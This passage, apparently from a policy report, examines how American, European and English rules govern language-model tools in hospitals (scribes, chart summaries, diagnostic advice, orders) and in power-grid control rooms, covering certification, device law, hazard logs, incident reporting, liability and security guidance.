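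Diagnostic advice is exempt only if it meets all four conditions. A model that reads a radiologist's written report may qualify, but one that reads the X-ray itself does not.

**Orders** can fall inside or outside the exemption. Hooper Lundy lists order sets tailored for clinicians among the exempt functions. When a scribe queues a blood test the doctor has just mentioned, that is clerical work, but adding a test she didn't mention is a recommendation. An agent that placed orders without a clinician's approval would be hard to fit into the exemption, because it would not be advising anyone.

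### The transparency rule and its removal

A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid losing money under Medicare's data-sharing programme.

ONC's 2024 rule, HTI-1, used certification to make AI tools more transparent. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these attributes, which included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how it would be maintained and monitored. Developers also had to assess and manage the tool's risks. According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology,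 and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, the rule probably covered LLMs when the EHR developer supplied them and clinicians used them to make decisions. It was less clear whether the rule covered a scribe that only wrote notes.

The rule required disclosure and not a minimum standard of accuracy. A vendor could have complied by reporting a poor result.

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing these requirements, along with much of the rest of the certification programme. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 28 December. The rule removes the source attributes and the risk management duty, among other requirements. In total it removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, fewer than the 34 proposed.

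ONC also weakened the rule on user-centred design, which required developers to test software with clinicians and report the results. Developers will now only have to attest that they follow a user-centred design process, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC kept the privacy and security criteria it had proposed to drop. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says these include user authentication and audit logs, which hospitals need to trace what an agent has done.

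### The arguments over federal checks

ONC said it made the change because few clinicians opened the source attributes while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. It also argues that lower costs will let more companies compete in a market that a few vendors dominate. Ryan Howells, a consultant to digital health companies, told HealthDay (2026) that the old rules put "way too much burden" on EHR systems.

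The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7% ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1,544 million), based on the annual figure in Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The estimate covers the whole rule, so the AI provisions account for only part of it. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes developers will spend the savings on new technology rather than lower their prices.

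Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health who worked on the experiment with planted errors in patient messages, told HealthDay in May 2026 that there is "currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribes at the federal level. The final rule was still five months away and the source attributes still applied, so his objection is mainly to a gap that HTI-5 did not create. Ratwani, who studies how people use technology, also worried that weaker design rules would lead to confusing screens on which a doctor could pick the wrong drug. HealthDay describes a comparison of 11 scribes for the Veterans Health Administration, in which the software wrote worse notes than people did across five simulated visits. The published study left out the vendors' names, so a hospital couldn't use it to choose a product.

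The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the AI requirements. Even the EHR Association, the developers' trade group, was divided, though its chair, Leigh Burchell, told HealthDay that it favoured openness about the data AI tools rely on. After the final rule, the association welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the source attributes (EHR Association, 2026).

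ONC is probably right that a doctor on a night shift won't read 31 items about a model. But Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters said the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety is even weaker for LLMs, because the FDA exempts many of the same tools and expanded the exemption in January. For those tools, the main remaining federal safeguard is the discrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to reduce bias in decision tools. The rule would not address a summary that omitted allergies equally often for every patient group.

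Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so again with every model update. A large hospital group has the bargaining power to insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's terms.

ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC also wants future certification to "move beyond read-only interactions" (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). More outside software could then write to the record, which makes it more important to decide who checks what an agent writes.

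### Privacy law and voluntary guidance

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, applies to all five uses when a supplier handles identifiable patient data for a hospital. Before use, the supplier must sign a contract that limits what it may do with the data, and both parties must assess the security risks. After a breach, the hospital must notify the affected patients within 60 days.

None of this tests accuracy, because a scribe can wrongly record that a patient has heart disease without disclosing anything to an outsider. HIPAA's closest provision lets patients ask a hospital to correct their records, and the hospital normally has 60 days to respond. But the patient has to find the error first. The London man whose NHS record wrongly listed diabetes learned of it only because he was invited to eye screening.

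The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals put named people in charge of AI, tell patients when it is used in their care, check tools for bias, train staff, monitor performance and report safety events confidentially. The guidance covers AI scribes and summaries that the FDA does not review, but it is voluntary, and a hospital can keep its accreditation without following it. Vendors do not have to supply the information hospitals need to monitor the tools well.

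### How two European laws combine

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also regulates software according to the maker's intended purpose. Software counts as a device if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, but not if it only stores, transmits or searches records. Software that counts as a device on this basis normally belongs to class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. For these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the maker's evidence before the device is sold. After sale, the maker must monitor the device and report serious incidents to national authorities.

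The EU's AI Act builds on that classification. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. An LLM sold to suggest diagnoses would usually be high-risk, but a scribe that only transcribes speech would not. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients and safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply.

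The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training and test data, write technical documentation, design the system to keep logs, and show that it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. For a medical device, the notified body can check these requirements when it assesses the device evidence. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it.

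The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since physicians trained in AI still followed wrong suggestions in the trial described earlier.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, device law and data protection law remain the main safeguards. A system already on the market when they take effect generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the underlying LLM might count as such a change,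 but a supplier that updates a model without announcing it has an incentive to argue otherwise.

The device regulation exempts hospitals that build their own devices from most of its requirements if, among other conditions, they document the device, do not transfer it to another organisation and can show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. Saint-Luc's chart assistant might qualify if it counted as a device.

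### England's hazard logs and safety officers

In England, two legally binding standards cover health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the supplier and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. The supplier and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, and keep a hazard log. Each must also write a clinical safety case report before the software goes into use.

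A hazard log lists what could go wrong, why, how badly it could hurt a patient and what reduces the risk. An entry for a scribe might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Causes | The software misheard the word, or the model left it out |
| Possible harm | A later doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction |
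| Existing control | The clinician reads the note before signing |
| Further control | The software asks the clinician to confirm allergies in a separate field |
| Remaining risk | Severe but unlikely, with the reason for accepting it |

The supplier gives its safety case to the hospital, which records local hazards, such as a noisy ward or staff who share a login, in its own hazard log. Both have to update their logs after incidents and significant software changes. The Anima error, for example, would have required a new entry for staff saving the wrong version of a draft.

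These standards come closest to requiring the evidence that American hospitals lack for scribes, but they set no maximum error rate and do not require a regulator to approve the safety case before use. A hospital could write that the clinician reads the note and score the remaining risk as low without measuring how many errors clinicians miss. The officer also works for the organisation whose software she assesses.

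In April 2025 NHS England published guidance telling organisations that use ambient scribes to complete the DCB0160 process and a data protection assessment, and to ensure clinicians review the output. NHS England also said that a product that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device, so its maker must register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in at least class I, the lowest class. Makers of class I software declare its compliance themselves. The guidance did not stop clinicians from adopting tools informally, and in June 2025 NHS England warned that staff were widely using scribes that did not comply.

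### Reporting errors after launch

The FDA's rules on reporting deaths and serious injuries cover devices, so they don't apply to most AI scribes and summaries. In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI extended its voluntary, confidential Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) also describes an ECRI survey of 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety and risk. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

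Those percentages count people, so they do not give an error rate. They probably also miss the most harmful cases. A clinician who corrects a wrong dose before signing can report the error, but it has harmed no one. If she misses it, the patient may be harmed, possibly without anyone connecting the injury to the draft.

Suppose 1,000 model errors harm patients in a year. If staff discover 20% of them, recognise in half of those cases that a model wrote the text, and report a tenth of the errors they recognise as the model's, the network receives ten reports. If better training doubles the share that staff report, the network receives twenty, although no more patients were harmed. A hospital with no reports may have excellent software, or its staff may never look for errors. The hospital needs a record of which text a model wrote and regular checks of signed notes to tell which is the case.

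A regulator can use records from Medicare's WISeR pilot to see how often human reviewers overrule the AI. The pilot uses AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, so it isn't an EHR tool. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the share to 84% by approving 22 of every 38 requests the AI had not. Nonalgorithmic reports that the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors without announcing it. The demands became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

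In Britain, makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and NHS staff can record safety events in a national system. To report a model's error, staff have to notice that something went wrong and that a model was involved.

### Who is liable for a signed draft

Courts have decided few cases about notes written by LLMs, so ordinary negligence law is the best guide. It would guide a claim, for example, if a doctor had signed the note containing an aspirin instruction in the UC Davis scribe pilot and the patient had then taken the aspirin and bled.

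The doctor would be the most obvious defendant. She adopted the note as her own by signing it, and she had been in the room, where nobody prescribed aspirin. A patient suing her in the United States would have to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error and that the error caused the bleeding. The hospital could be liable as her employer, or for its own failure to choose, test or monitor the software properly. The case against the hospital would be stronger if it had already found invented prescriptions in its pilot and then rolled out the scribe without further checks.

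The vendor is harder to sue because American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product under product liability law. A vendor can also argue that its contract required a clinician to check every note, and the contract may make the hospital pay for claims. HealthDay reported that the American College of Physicians warned ONC that less clarity about AI tools could raise liability costs. HHS asked for views on AI liability in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark A Strategic Pivot In Federal Health IT Policy*.

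The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give injured patients a clearer route to compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In England, the NHS generally pays negligence claims against its hospital staff. In its guidance on AI scribes, NHS England warns organisations that they may be liable for claims arising from these products.

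A good argument for holding the doctor responsible is that only she and the patient know what happened during the visit. But she can't change the model, and the experiments with planted errors suggest that many careful doctors would miss some mistakes. If she carries most of the liability, the vendor and the hospital have less reason to reduce the number of errors that reach her.

### The rules for each use

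The table shows what suppliers and hospitals must demonstrate, before use and afterwards. Privacy and data protection law applies to every row.

| Use | United States | European Union | England | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Nothing to the FDA before or after, if it only records | Device evidence only if it has a medical purpose | Safety cases by supplier and hospital, kept up to date; MHRA registration if it summarises | No regime sets a maximum error rate |
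| Chart summary | As for scribes, unless it interprets the record | As for scribes | Safety cases; device rules if it has a medical purpose | Nobody has to count omissions |
| Message draft | Usually nothing to the FDA if a clinician reviews it | Device evidence if it gives medical advice about the patient | Safety cases; device rules if it has a medical purpose | Nobody has to prove that reviewers catch errors |
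| Diagnostic advice | Nothing if exempt; otherwise evidence to the FDA before sale and injury reports after | Evidence to a notified body before sale, incident reports after; AI Act duties from August 2028 | Safety cases, device rules and incident reports to the MHRA | American makers decide for themselves whether they are exempt |
| Order | Often exempt if a clinician decides; probably a device if the software acts alone | Probably as for diagnostic advice if the software chooses the treatment | Safety cases; device rules if the software chooses the treatment | No regime has specific rules for agents that write to the record |

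## Rules and oversight for language models in grid operations

North American regulators require a utility to keep the grid within its limits and can fine it for failing to do so, whatever software it uses. They do not approve control-room software in advance, so a utility can try a language model without a licence, but it remains responsible for any violation the model causes.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

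During the 2003 blackout, NERC's reliability policies were voluntary. Congress changed this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the following year FERC, the federal energy regulator, put NERC in charge of writing mandatory standards. NERC drafts each standard with engineers from the industry, and companies vote on it. FERC then approves the standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject but can't write one itself.

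Six Regional Entities, including Texas RE, do most of the auditing. NERC reported more than 1,800 registered companies and over 100 standards in its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024. US fines can exceed $1.5 million a day for each violation, though most are far smaller.

NERC's authority covers the high-voltage grid and the power plants that keep it reliable, but not local distribution. An LLM that helps a city utility restore power to a neighbourhood is therefore mostly a matter for state regulators.

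### Duties that already apply

None of the main operating standards mentions language models. Each places a duty on the company that runs the grid or on the systems it uses, so the duty still applies when an LLM does part of the work. The table lists the most important duties and a gap that an LLM could create in meeting each one.

| Duty and standard | What the utility must do | Possible gap with an LLM |
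|---|---|---|
| Operating limits (TOP-001) | Assess the grid, including likely failures, at least every 30 minutes; correct a breach of the most critical limits within 30 minutes at most | The assessment can't reveal an outage that is missing from its data |
| Certified operators (PER-003) | Staff real-time positions with people who hold a NERC certificate | Nobody certifies the LLM whose advice they follow |
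| Sound tools (TOP-010) | Have procedures for judging the quality of the data and analysis behind each assessment | A chatbot may influence the operator without being part of the assessment |
| Change control (CIP-010) | Record the software on important control systems, and authorise and check changes | A supplier can change a model that runs elsewhere |
| Cyber protection (other CIP standards) | Restrict and log access to control systems | An LLM that only advises may fall outside most of the rules |
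| Event reporting (EOP-004 and CIP-008) | Report listed events, such as a control centre losing all monitoring for 30 minutes, and certain cyber incidents | Wrong advice is not a listed event |

TOP-010 also requires a monitor that warns operators when their alarm software fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. If an LLM summarised the alarms and then stopped including new ones, the monitor might not detect the fault, because the alarm software itself would still be working.

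Suppose an outage-review system like California's misreads the end date of one line's maintenance and recommends approving work on a second line. Another standard, TOP-002, requires the operator to study the next day's conditions, but if that study uses the same wrong date, it will show no problem. The next afternoon, the flow on a third line exceeds a critical limit, and the operator redispatches generation to bring it back under the limit within 20 minutes. Because she has met the time limit and no customer has lost power, the utility would ordinarily have nothing to report. The standards have served their main purpose, but nobody outside the company learns that an LLM misread the date, so other utilities with the same software get no warning.

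Separate requirements apply when an LLM handles sensitive information about control systems. Texas RE's *Grid Transformation* lists two standards that apply when a utility stores such information in the cloud. It also advises utilities to reassess their controls when they adopt new technology. Of the two standards, CIP-011 covers identifying and protecting the information, and CIP-004 covers who may have access to it. A planner who pastes a protected substation diagram into a public chatbot could therefore put her company in violation, even if the chatbot's answer is correct and nobody acts on it.

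### What NERC and FERC have issued

NERC's early view of AI was mostly favourable. In comments to the Department of Energy, it suggested that AI could help with forecasting, maintenance, voltage control and fault diagnosis, though it called this view preliminary. NERC compiled the list from public sources, including a 2016 slide deck and some AI-generated text, so the list is weak evidence that any of these uses works.

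Two of NERC's suggestions look riskier in light of the failures described earlier. One was to let AI adjust protection settings automatically as conditions change. The other was to let less experienced operators perform the tasks of senior ones. Less experienced operators may be the least able to recognise bad advice. NERC also suggested that AI could screen utilities' compliance records, with staff reviewing the violations it flagged. Staff would not see the violations it missed unless they also checked a sample of the records it had passed.

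Folkerth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and CIP*, a column for the Regional Entity ReliabilityFirst, suggested that machine learning could produce valid alerts from large volumes of grid sensor data, but stressed that his opinions were not binding. In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. Utilities can draw on the white paper but are not required to follow it, because only approved standards are binding.

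Since then NERC has concentrated on whether its cybersecurity standards still fit the grid. In January 2026 it released its *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* to evaluate the standards against emerging risks, including AI and use of the cloud (Buchanan, 2026). Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that "the operating environment is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development".

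The main concern in Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* is the growing number of small systems with the lightest protection, rather than AI. The CIP standards sort control systems into high, medium and low impact, and the Roadmap reports that the grid depends increasingly on the low-impact group, which includes many newer solar and wind plants. In March 2026, FERC tightened the rules for this group in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP–003–11*. Utilities will have to protect the passwords of remote users and detect intrusions, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*.

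This matters for LLMs because one company may control many small plants from a single office. If that office is rated low impact, an LLM agent there could face light rules even though a mistake could affect all the plants at once. FERC's auditors have found similar arrangements. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's account of the staff report on the 2026 audits, describes affiliates and vendors that control groups of generators, and shared control centres rated low impact. The auditors also raised AI tools' access under CIP-004, so they are already applying a standard written for people to AI.

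The cloud has been harder to fit into the rules. WECC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* reports that a NERC team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to adapt the existing standards and add one for the cloud. The team gave up because the existing standards needed too many changes and the new one would have been huge. It then proposed a separate series of standards and published it for comment in December. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes this "100-series" as a parallel, more flexible set of rules better suited to the cloud and outside suppliers. If NERC and FERC adopt it, utilities may find it easier to use a supplier's LLM with protected systems, without any new rule on how accurate the LLM has to be.

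FERC can act faster when it chooses to. On 16 July 2026, it ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads by the end of the year, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. The order addresses sudden swings in these sites' electricity use. FERC has set no similar deadline for rules on AI that advises the people running the grid.

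### The guidance of December 2025

The most detailed official advice on language models in control systems comes from security agencies. Nine of them published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven others from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is voluntary and covers all critical infrastructure, not only electricity.

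It has four principles:

- **Understand AI:** learn its particular risks, train staff and ask how suppliers developed the system.
- **Consider its use in OT:** check whether an established tool would do the job, and protect the data the AI would need.
- **Establish governance and assurance:** decide who is responsible, test the system away from live equipment, and include it in ordinary security audits.
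- **Build in oversight and failsafes:** monitor the system, keep people involved in important decisions, and plan for its failure.

The agencies advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people or property. They expect LLMs to work mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from OT, and predictive models to work closer to the equipment.

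The agencies accept AI recommendations that support an operator's decision, but their advice is harder to apply when the operator has very little time to respond. The operator then formally makes the decision, but the LLM may have determined it. A utility could ask whether the operator has enough time and data to reject the LLM's recommendation. California's outage reviewers, who work hours ahead, usually would, but an operator responding to a cascading failure would not.

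CISA and its partners want utilities to push data out of the OT network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. Where data goes on to a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and an audited holding area. This guidance suits eGridGPT's basic design better than NLR's alarm assistant, which requires a path back into the control system to restart a data link or redispatch generation after the operator presses "yes".

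They also advise against sharing sensitive data with models that outside companies host. Network diagrams and equipment settings deserve special protection because they stay useful to an attacker for years. A voltage reading normally loses its value quickly, but if a supplier trains a model on it, the model may retain some of the information for much longer.

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They want staff to learn to check an AI's output against other sources, such as voltage readings. Logs should identify the AI separately from any person or ordinary program, which would help with auditing when an agent works through an employee's account.

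Utilities should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose 1,000 alarms arrive in an hour, two of them urgent, and an LLM correctly marks both as urgent but also marks 1% of the harmless ones. Even at this low error rate, about ten of the 12 urgent warnings the operator sees would be false and waste her time.

**Fallback.** Each process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The utility should decide in advance how poorly the AI can perform before staff switch back, and include AI failures in its emergency procedures. The agencies also warn of the loss of manual skills described earlier, and New York's 2026 audit of utilities' use of AI cited a risk of growing dependency. NERC already requires utilities to plan for losing a control centre and to test the plan every year, so they could practise working without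 the LLM during that test.

The agencies recommend contracts that require a supplier to say where AI is embedded in its product, let the customer switch the AI off, and warn customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. The warning requirement would partly fill the gap in the outage example, because a supplier that learned of the misread date would have to tell its other customers.

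The advice is less useful on how accurate a system must be. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, the agencies specify that collecting data must use no more than 80% of the network's capacity and that downtime should fall by 25%, but they require only that false alarms be "rare". They acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment. They also consider it an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

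### Europe and Great Britain

The EU's AI Act regulates some grid software as a product. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. For critical infrastructure, the Act's introductory text narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It also excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

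An LLM that chose which customers to disconnect to prevent equipment damage would probably qualify, but a chatbot that looks up procedures probably would not, even though a wrong answer could contribute to an accident. Alarm summaries and outage reviews are harder to classify because they are partly meant to keep the grid secure but protect it only through the people who read them. The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. The maker must document why the exemption applies. A vendor of outage-review software would have an incentive to describe its product as preparatory in this way.

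Under the Act, a grid operator that turns a general-purpose model into a safety component counts as the maker and takes on the maker's duties. These duties apply to grid uses from December 2027 and include reporting serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The NIS2 directive is one of two cybersecurity laws that apply whether or not the AI counts as high-risk. It requires larger electricity companies to manage risks to their networks and software, including those from suppliers, and to keep backups. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be held liable for failures. After a significant incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. NIS2 could cover an outage caused by an LLM, because its definition of an incident is not limited to attacks.

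The EU's network code on cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, adds rules specific to cross-border electricity flows. Authorities identify the companies whose compromise would do the most damage, and those companies must meet common security requirements, including requirements for what they buy. They must share information about a reportable cyberattack within four hours. These rules could expose a tampered model or a weak supplier, but they do not require anyone to measure how often an LLM gives operators wrong advice.

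Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. The guidance covers governance, risk management and staff skills. In it, Ofgem asks companies to aim for AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance creates no new obligations, and network companies remain bound by their licences and by existing safety and cybersecurity law. Ofgem's approach, like North America's, therefore makes the company answerable for the result, but Ofgem gives more explicit advice about AI.

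### Are technology-neutral standards enough?

Some compliance specialists see no need for separate AI rules. NAES, which sells compliance services to power companies, argues that utilities should review AI the same way they review other tools that affect reliability, by asking whether its use is "governed, traceable, and reviewable". A power line's limit is the same whether an operator takes advice from a colleague, a spreadsheet or an LLM. With technology-neutral standards, regulators also don't have to predict which kinds of model utilities will use by the time a rule takes effect.

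Critics reply that the standards were written for predictable software and vetted people. Tom Alrich points out in Energy Central that almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI, so they neither permit nor forbid it. T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI* says the industry has no unified security principles for designing AI into OT. The December 2025 guidance offers some, but utilities don't have to follow them.

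The critics' best example is change control. A utility records which version of conventional software it has installed and reviews the software when that version changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update a model and change a tool's behavior without changing the CIP-010 record, so the update may never trigger a review. CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into LLMs, so even a review before installation would reveal less about them than about conventional software.

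The history of the CIP standards also suggests that neutral wording is not enough. NERC had to revise 11 standards before utilities could make full use of virtual machines, and FERC approved the revisions in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The cloud team then found that the existing standards could not be extended far enough to cover cloud services. If the standards needed revision to deal with where software runs, they are unlikely to be adequate as written for software whose behaviour can vary from one request to the next.

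But this argument applies more to the standards for managing software and access than to those for operating the grid. The duties to respect limits and restore N-1 security don't depend on software being predictable, and they still apply when a tool gives bad advice. A complete set of AI standards would also be hard to write well now, because few utilities use LLMs in control rooms and nobody has published their error rates there. NERC could close the clearest gaps sooner, however good the models become. It could treat the model version, its standing instructions and its permitted tools as part of the recorded configuration, and require utilities to report near misses in which an LLM misled an operator.

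Grid operators buy their main control software from a few suppliers and must meet mandatory standards for how the grid performs, which auditors can check against measured flows and voltages. Outside the EU's high-risk category, however, no regulator has to see evidence that an LLM gives sound advice before an operator relies on it. In hospitals, American and European device law can require evidence about a product before a doctor uses it, but wide exemptions leave out most AI scribes and summary tools, and no regulator limits how many wrong statements a hospital's records may contain.
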